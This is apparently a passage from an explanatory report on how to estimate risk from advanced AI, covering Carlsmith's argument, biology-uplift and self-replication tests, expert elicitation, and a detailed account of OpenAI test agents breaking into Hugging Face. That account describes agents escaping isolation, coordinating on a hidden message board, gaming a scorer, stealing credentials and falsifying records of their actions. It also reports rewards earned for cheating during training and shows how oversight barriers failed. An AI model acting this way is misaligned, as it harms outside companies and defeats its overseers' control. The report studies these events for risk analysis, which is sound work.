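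Grace's objection to the argument from incentives is that "goal-directed" can mean several things. Customers want a system that gets things done, and it might do that by following many learned routines rather than by choosing every action to maximise one score. A system that ran Walmart profitably wouldn't necessarily look for new technology to manipulate everyone's brain. If single-minded maximisers tend to cause trouble, companies also have a reason to avoid them, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules. A commenter under her post replies that competition favours the more goal-directed system, because the best possible investor earns more than one that behaves like a human investor. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation, but his argument still depends on systems planning to gain power in circumstances where nobody trained them to, so Grace's distinction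 matters for his later premises.

Against the Difficulty premise, Grace argues that an AI system's values may not have to be perfect. People's values differ too, and society survives. One well-known argument is that leaving out a single human value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. She compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. AI systems trained on many photographs rarely leave out the nose, so AI systems might learn human values just as accurately.

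The comparison with faces has two weaknesses. First, as another commenter points out, anyone can check a face, but people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they value. Second, knowing human values is different from sharing them. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess, which would not try to win if it were made more intelligent, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good". Grace herself acknowledges that a system that only pretended to share its developers' goals could have almost any values.

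She also doubts that most goals would make a takeover worthwhile. She would like some good romance, for example, but trying to conquer the universe wouldn't be a sensible way to find it. Suppose a system can get 80 per cent of what it wants by doing its job, everything if a takeover succeeds, and nothing if it fails. A takeover is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. But if the system wants paperclips, and its job yields a million while a takeover yields a trillion, any chance above one in a million is enough. So the danger comes mainly from goals that more resources can always advance further. It also depends on how far ahead the system's goals extend, since a system that cares only about winning today's chess game has no reason to accumulate resources for years. Ngo and colleagues expect developers to train systems on longer and longer tasks, which could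 weaken this protection.

Several of Grace's objections concern Disempowerment. One is that people owe most of their power to knowledge and tools they inherit from others, not to individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So a system somewhat cleverer than any person would not suddenly outperform society. Another objection is that people would have AI tools of their own, and could refuse to pay AI systems or let them own property.

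The usual reply is that an AI system could read most of what people have written, run as many copies, and coordinate with them quickly, so it wouldn't be a lone genius. Grace agrees that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so she presents this objection mainly as a reason to expect a slower loss of control. Carlsmith's premise allows for a slower loss, because it concerns the combined effect of many systems over decades.

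Her broadest objection is that the same argument would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power, and can do far more than any individual, but few people expect a company like Walmart to end civilisation. Carlsmith notes that corporations still depend on human abilities and values, which limits them in ways that wouldn't limit a fully artificial organisation. Grace answers such replies by saying that the argument should then include those limits. Her criticism is fair, and it would improve a causal model, which would have to specify which limits keep corporations safe and at what point they would no longer constrain AI. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

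### Does multiplying the steps make the risk look too small?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. With an even chance of surviving each stage, Trump would have had about a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination. His win doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, since unlikely things happen. But a candidate who is strong enough to survive four stages will probably survive the fifth, and an estimate that uses the same even odds at every stage leaves this out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls such reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy".

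Carlsmith's premises could be related in the same way. This example assumes an even chance that researchers find a reliable way to detect an AI system's goals. The numbers below are invented, but their averages match Carlsmith's.

| Premise | With the method | Without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Damage | 35% | 95% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 10% | 70% | 40% |
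| All three | 0.35% | 47% | 23% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 10 per cent, less than half the correct 23 per cent. With Carlsmith's other three probabilities included, the risk of catastrophe is 11.6 per cent rather than 5.1 per cent. The mistake is to use the averages of 65 and 40 per cent for Damage and Disempowerment. If Difficulty is true, the researchers have probably not found their method, so the chance of Damage rises to 88 per cent. If Damage is also true, the chance of Disempowerment rises to 67 per cent.

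Carlsmith may not have made this mistake. He meant each probability to be conditional on the earlier premises, and if he succeeded, multiplying them is correct. His critics doubt that people can estimate such probabilities well. An earlier premise can also make a later one less likely. For example, a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting to prevent Disempowerment.

The number of steps can distort the result too. If someone is reluctant to give any claim more than 90 per cent, ten near-certain steps will have a combined probability of about 35 per cent. If each step really has a 99 per cent chance, the combined probability should be about 90 per cent. *Threat Model Literature Review* lists this among the possible weaknesses of Carlsmith's argument.

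A list of steps also covers only one route. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, or a system without all three properties might seek power. He leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe altogether, whereas Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind place misalignment beside misuse, mistakes and structural risks. If one route has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and an independent route has a 3 per cent chance, the combined risk is:

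1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 0.0785, or about 8 per cent

In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agrees that the multiple-stage problem deserves attention. But he doesn't think forecasters should stop dividing claims into parts, because someone who judges the conclusion directly can easily overlook how many things have to happen first. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that this offers limited protection, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

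In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares considers 5 per cent much too low. He would instead list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival required four things, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, humanity would have only a 41 per cent chance of surviving. Both lists can use valid arithmetic, but they rest on different assumptions about what happens if nobody does anything special, and the form of the argument doesn't show which assumption is right.

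Some evidence suggests that the step-by-step form affects people's answers. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports the estimates of superforecasters, generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts. Their median (middle) probability for all six premises together was 1 per cent in May 2023, while multiplying their median for each premise gives 0.2 per cent. Critics of multiplication would expect a gap in this direction, but using medians can produce one by itself. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 40 and 90 per cent, the second 90 and 40, and the third 40 and 40. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 36, 36 and 16 per cent, with a median of 36. The median for each step is 40 per cent, and multiplying those medians gives 16 per cent.

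A better test compares the product of each person's step probabilities with their own estimate of the overall risk. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44 per cent, but put the overall risk at 65 per cent. Anyone whose figures differ like this should work out whether the gap comes from routes the argument leaves out, from dependence between the steps, or from a number they don't really believe.

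Separating the argument into steps helps people locate a disagreement, even when the total is unreliable. The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, but were far more optimistic about what would happen afterwards, with a median of 5 per cent for Disempowerment against his 40 per cent. Another reviewer arrived at a total of 0.00002 per cent, mainly by giving Difficulty 0.1 per cent and Disempowerment 0.5 per cent. Evidence that AI will arrive sooner would do little to reduce these disagreements.

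### From a list to a network

A Bayesian network, which belongs to the third degree of specification, can represent how premises depend on one another, which a list leaves the forecaster to work out. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project used this approach to map disagreements about advanced AI, including how fast its abilities will grow and whether training will produce deceptive systems. The aim was to find the cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The influence diagram by Martin and his co-authors continues this work using Carlsmith's premises.

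In the invented example, the detection method would be a node with arrows to Difficulty, Damage and Disempowerment. An analyst could then calculate that the risk of catastrophe would fall from 11.6 to 0.17 per cent if a research programme made sure that the method existed, and rise to 23 per cent if the method turned out to be impossible. Carlsmith's six numbers aren't enough to calculate either change, because they don't show how a change in one cause would affect several steps.

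The calculation depends on the diagram having the right arrows. For example, a method that made AI systems seem safe would probably persuade more companies to use them, so the diagram should also have an arrow from the method to Incentives. Without it, the analyst would overestimate the method's benefit.

Some arrows in MTAIR's map don't represent causes. Its analogies with human evolution, for example, may reasonably affect what somebody believes about AI, but changing how humans evolved wouldn't make AI safer.

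Without arrows like these, the network would be an untested causal model. Where its probabilities come from asking people, we can use it to work out what their opinions imply, and perhaps to find contradictions among them, but not to show that they are true. An economist might reasonably reject a survey as a model and ask for equations that derive the behaviour of AI companies and regulators from their incentives. Such equations would help most with Incentives and Damage, which depend heavily on competition. They would help less with Difficulty, which depends on what training does to a neural network. Researchers can investigate that at least partly through experiments on existing systems.

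## What tests and incidents show about single steps

Researchers have now directly measured some steps in the misuse and takeover pathways, but the evidence supports causal claims to very different degrees. A randomised trial can show that AI made a difference, but only for the people, tasks and models in the trial. Incidents prove that something can happen outside a test, though each usually has several possible causes.

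### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse to make a virus. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy over 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written protocol.

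The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off, and another 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks.

Suppose the researchers had instead compared people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. The users might have been keener, or might have turned to AI because they were struggling, and either could change how often they succeeded. As in the smoke alarm problem, P(success | uses AI) can differ from P(success | do(uses AI)). Random assignment removes this difference because it puts similar numbers of keen and struggling people in both groups.

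With only nine successes, chance could still have strongly affected the result. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and a group of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI didn't help.

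Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues ran an analysis after the trial that pooled all five tasks, which also included measuring liquids and measuring RNA. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more participants reached the step with AI than without it. An analysis done after the fact is weaker evidence than a significant result on the main measure would have been.

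The same statistical model puts the increase for the whole sequence at only 1.32, while multiplying 1.42 for each of the three core tasks gives almost 2.9. The increases can be multiplied only if each is measured among people who have completed the previous step. Many of those who can do the hardest task would have managed the others without help.

Measuring the later steps separately is difficult even in a randomised trial, because the people who reach them are no longer a random sample. In an invented example, 40 people in each group can pass the first step unaided, and half of them then pass the second. AI gets another 10 weaker people through the first step, and one of them passes the second. The success rate at the second step is 20 out of 40 without AI and 21 out of 50 with it, so AI seems to do harm there even though one more person has finished. Participants in the real trial likewise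 had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus, and Hong and colleagues warn against causal conclusions about individual tasks.

The trial bears on part of one factor in the four-factor formula for expected harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the trial didn't measure whether AI would lead more people to try. Hong and colleagues say that their result is not a worst-case estimate. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences, and users may learn to ask better questions. It is less clear whether that would also teach someone to keep cells free of contamination, since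 much of that skill is manual.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a more worrying result. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The two findings are compatible, because writing a protocol comes before carrying it out. An analyst who applied the factor of five to the whole pathway would be assuming that AI helps as much with lab work as with writing protocols.

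### The parts of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be hard to switch off, so this ability matters for Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, and some forecasters treat it as a crux. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from AISI, divides the ability into four parts: obtaining money and computers, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, running the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running for a long time.

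The researchers gave 86 tasks to five leading models. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many companies require of customers, and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating, but were improving rapidly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models of the third quarter of 2025 were likewise better at obtaining money and computers than at the later stages of replication.

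These tests are more informative when a model fails, because a model that can't do one part can't do the whole if that part is necessary. A model that passes every part separately may still fail to combine them, especially outside a sandbox, a closed environment where AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors where it could. The tests also measure only what a model can do when asked, not whether it would try unasked.

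Even inferring from a failed step that a model can't complete the whole task depends on having the right list of steps. A model that can't pass an identity check might use someone else's account, in which case failing the check wouldn't stop it. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI used other people's accounts, though not to copy themselves.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts describe how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

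The attack happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure its models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible.

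The agents' aims have to be inferred from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for a way to cheat. On 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove they had solved their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a "causal" scorer, their term for an automatic scorer that checks how the codes were obtained. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fake a legitimate solution, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

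About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues took 100 that joined in the busiest hour and used an AI system to classify their reasons. About 60 per cent joined mainly to understand the scorer or get at its code, and about 30 per cent mainly to find solutions or records of other agents' work. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better test result.

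Several barriers should have stopped them:

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| No direct access to the internet | Agents got out through the shared software service |
| Isolation from other agents | Agents used the same service as a message board |
| Staff who noticed unusual activity | A team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and a security alert followed on 27 June, but staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
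| Repairs after an outage on 4 July | OpenAI closed one weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day by another route |
| The agents' own restraint | Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them |

The first two barriers, which look separate, failed together because both depended on one service. The next two failed for human reasons. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise in early July that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

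Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also misused accounts at other companies. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

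OpenAI played little part in ending the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. It stopped all use of the research model on 25 July.

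In the activity that OpenAI noticed on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model also found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. So one group's break-in can make the next one easier even if no agent has a goal that extends beyond its own task. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

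### Which conditions mattered

One incident can't show which of its conditions were necessary. OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents, and has different kinds of evidence for each part of this explanation.

Impossible tasks were strongly associated with discussion on the message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and hard tasks take longer, so working time may explain the association. Running the test again without the impossible tasks, but with the same working time, would help to separate the two explanations.

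OpenAI also searched the records of the model's training and found that agents had earned rewards for cheating and for exploring parts of the system they weren't supposed to use. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. This is specification gaming. Cheating and this kind of exploration both became more common during training, as one would expect if the rewards caused them. Training a similar model without those rewards would be a firmer test.

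OpenAI ran an experiment on safeguards. It repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. This comes closest to a causal claim, because OpenAI changed a condition and observed the result. But the experiment was preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own product. It also changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

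OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim is harder to assess because it assumes the agents would have done the same things with a monitor in place. They had put great effort into deceiving a check that didn't exist, so they might have acted differently if there had been a real one.

METR has called for independent investigations that would go further. Investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would remove the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The work could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit. They could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public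 information from their report. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of it, and they can't rule out that it misled them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as American air-crash investigators.

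### Cheating on a test or seeking power

The incident shows that AI agents can act together, without permission, against a real company, even while recognising that they shouldn't. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. But another agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. In about 1,300 transcripts, however, Wijk and colleagues found at most six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent trying to do so.

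The incident doesn't show a lasting aim to gain power. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do. A commenter on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information happened to help.

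This reading is probably right about the aim, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents collected credentials and administrator rights to get a test score, much as Shah's imagined program sought power to make paperclips. They differ from the systems in Carlsmith's argument mainly in how far their plans extended. There is no good evidence that they wanted to keep their access after the test or had plans against the people in charge. At least a fifth of them showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small trials, but the reasoning that investigators saw was about fooling the automatic scorer. Signs of trying to deceive humans were rare and weak.

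Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, which fits badly with the idea that each agent was just trying to complete its task. One agent decided that ending its run was a "rational" sacrifice for the group, even though it still had much of its working time left. A possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, and the habit carried over to unfamiliar agents on a message board. Whatever the cause, this behavior is a problem for any safeguard that relies on one AI system to report on another.

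Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. How much it should change someone's estimate of the whole risk depends on what they expected before. Suppose two people agree that if AI agents ever take coordinated action against people's wishes, there is a 5 per cent chance it will eventually lead to catastrophe. One had thought such action 90 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent, so their estimates for the whole pathway were 4.5 and 0.5 per cent. After the incident both should estimate 5 per cent, which is a slight increase for the first person and a tenfold increase for the second.

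People disagree more about the later steps, as the superforecasters' low figure for Disempowerment showed. The incident also provides some evidence about those steps, and part of it is encouraging, since Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they first got in. But these agents were trying to pass a test, and when their stolen credentials stopped working, some assumed the service was down and decided to wait.

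## Asking experts for probabilities

No one can test the last steps in Carlsmith's argument unless AI systems first take power, so any probability for those steps has to rest on people's judgement. Several well-known researchers offered their judgements publicly in September 2026. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop deep learning, told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said nobody knows how to estimate it.

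Numbers like these are easily misreported. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's period as "within the next decade", but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade", which leaves only about four years. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists where data are lacking, is partly a way to prevent such confusion.

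### How a structured elicitation works

The organisers first define the event so precisely that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened. Ezra Karger, an economist who helps run the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), found that earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. His team spent about six months on definitions for one forecasting tournament, he says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

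Most organisers then follow some version of the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer. Each expert answers alone and writes down their reasons. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names, everyone revises, and the cycle may repeat. Suppose five engineers estimate how likely a dam's gate is to jam in a flood. Four say about 1 per cent, and the fifth says 20 per cent because ice once blocked a gate of the same design. Anonymity lets a junior engineer say this without contradicting the boss, and the written reason lets the others judge whether it applies to their dam. But people drift towards the middle because they dislike standing out, so agreement at the end doesn't prove the group has learned anything.

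The version Murray and colleagues used for cyberattacks therefore doesn't aim for agreement. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts use the discussion between rounds to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to weight them equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the true values. Suppose one expert's ranges contain 17, while a second expert gives ranges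 half as wide that contain only 8. The second expert sounds better informed but gets almost no weight, because Cooke's method multiplies a score for calibration by a score for how informative the ranges are. Narrow ranges therefore help only an expert whose ranges usually contain the true value.

Testing experts works well when the test questions resemble the real one. Engineers who estimate how often valves fail can be tested on other valves. There is no obvious set of test questions for human extinction, though FRI's tournament later came close to providing one.

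### The tournament of 2022

FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other dangers. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI swaps these two numbers, but its results show that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so there must have been more than 80.

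Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and FRI offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

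For AI, a "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Only about 30 of the experts who answered these questions were specialists in AI. The medians were:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
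| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the two groups gave nearly the same answer, about 0.004 per cent, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. This suggests that the experts don't simply exaggerate every danger or handle small probabilities badly. Karger points out that people can estimate a base rate for asteroids from millions of years of history, and the two groups could agree when they had evidence of that sort.

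Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they were trying to confirm what they already believed. Participants with strong fears about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when events could prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

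Participants give more ordinary reasons. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls that replies often took more than a week, and by then the original reasoning had faded from memory. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. So the experts' median reflects only those who agreed to take part and stayed, and they may well have been more worried than their colleagues.

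Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, FRI rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. This "reciprocal scoring" relies on the idea that people who understand others' reasoning also forecast well, which has some evidence behind it for short-range questions. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 per cent. Their scores give limited reason to trust these lower numbers, partly because the second group had only five people. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they belong to a small community that discusses forecasts all the time.

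### What the first 38 answers showed

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The percentages below are the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
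|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' greater accuracy on these four outcomes does not show that they are also more accurate about extinction. All four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones. They also bear on when capable AI arrives, and someone can be wrong about that but right about what it will do.

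Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups expected far more progress on climate technology than occurred. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

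FRI also found correlations close to zero between how well people did on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The best short-term forecasters disagreed about 2100 much as everyone else did. Using the 38 questions as test questions in Cooke's sense, and weighting participants by their scores, would therefore change the estimate for extinction very little.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

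In April and May 2023, FRI tried a more concentrated version with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. FRI recruited them through the effective altruism movement and through staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

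When the Forecasting Research Institute's study began, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1 per cent among the sceptics and 25 per cent among the concerned. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. They expected the best one to close about 5 per cent of the gap between their estimates, or roughly one percentage point. One strong candidate was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a positive finding would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. But they thought such a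 finding only about 1 per cent likely, so the average change they expected from it was less than 0.01 of a percentage point. The attack on Hugging Face falls short of such a finding, because the agents didn't copy themselves.

The two sides agreed on more than you would expect from their headline forecasts. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people, at least cognitively, at over 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of work. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned saw a 40 per cent chance. These outcomes included extinction and a large fall in population or wellbeing. The two sides differed about timing, as the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045 and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

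They also disagreed about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. They started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents.

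Readers of the study disputed what this difference means. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes several steps, while a sceptic can point to history. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. A third noticed that the concerned group's summary began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. Soares divides up the problem this way, and on that view the sceptics are the ones relying on a long argument. The sceptics' summary of the concerned position omitted this claim, so the two sides may have understood each other less well than FRI thought.

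### Averaging 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent

A government adviser who has to give the minister one number might take the average of the two groups' medians:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%

The adviser could instead convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds, take the square root and convert back. This is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 0.12 per cent to odds of about 0.0012, so the result is:

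√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%

The same two opinions give either 10 or 1.7 per cent, depending on the method. The methods' results also change very differently when one side changes its mind.

| Concerned | Sceptics | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.06% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.00012% | 10.00% | 0.055% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.06% | 2.8% |

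In the second row, the sceptics are a thousand times more confident, but the ordinary average hardly changes. As long as one side gives a high probability, the average depends almost entirely on that side. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because one person who says "one in a trillion" can pull it close to zero.

Whether the ordinary average or the geometric mean is better depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose two doctors examine a scan. One sees a tumour that kills 20 per cent of patients, and the other sees a growth that kills 0.12 per cent. If each doctor is equally likely to be right, the patient's risk is about 10 per cent, so the ordinary average is correct. Now suppose both doctors recognise the same tumour, but each misjudges its danger by some unknown factor. One has probably guessed too high and the other too low, and the geometric mean lets these errors cancel.

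The dispute about AI looks more like the case of the doctors who see different tumours, since the two groups expect the future to unfold in different ways. That is a reason to use the ordinary average, but not to weight the groups equally. An adviser who gives the sceptics' view nine times the weight of the other gets 2.1 per cent, and the 38 resolved questions are no guide to choosing the weights. The final figure therefore depends heavily on the adviser's own opinion about whom to trust, even if the minister sees only the figure.

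### Asking what would change the number

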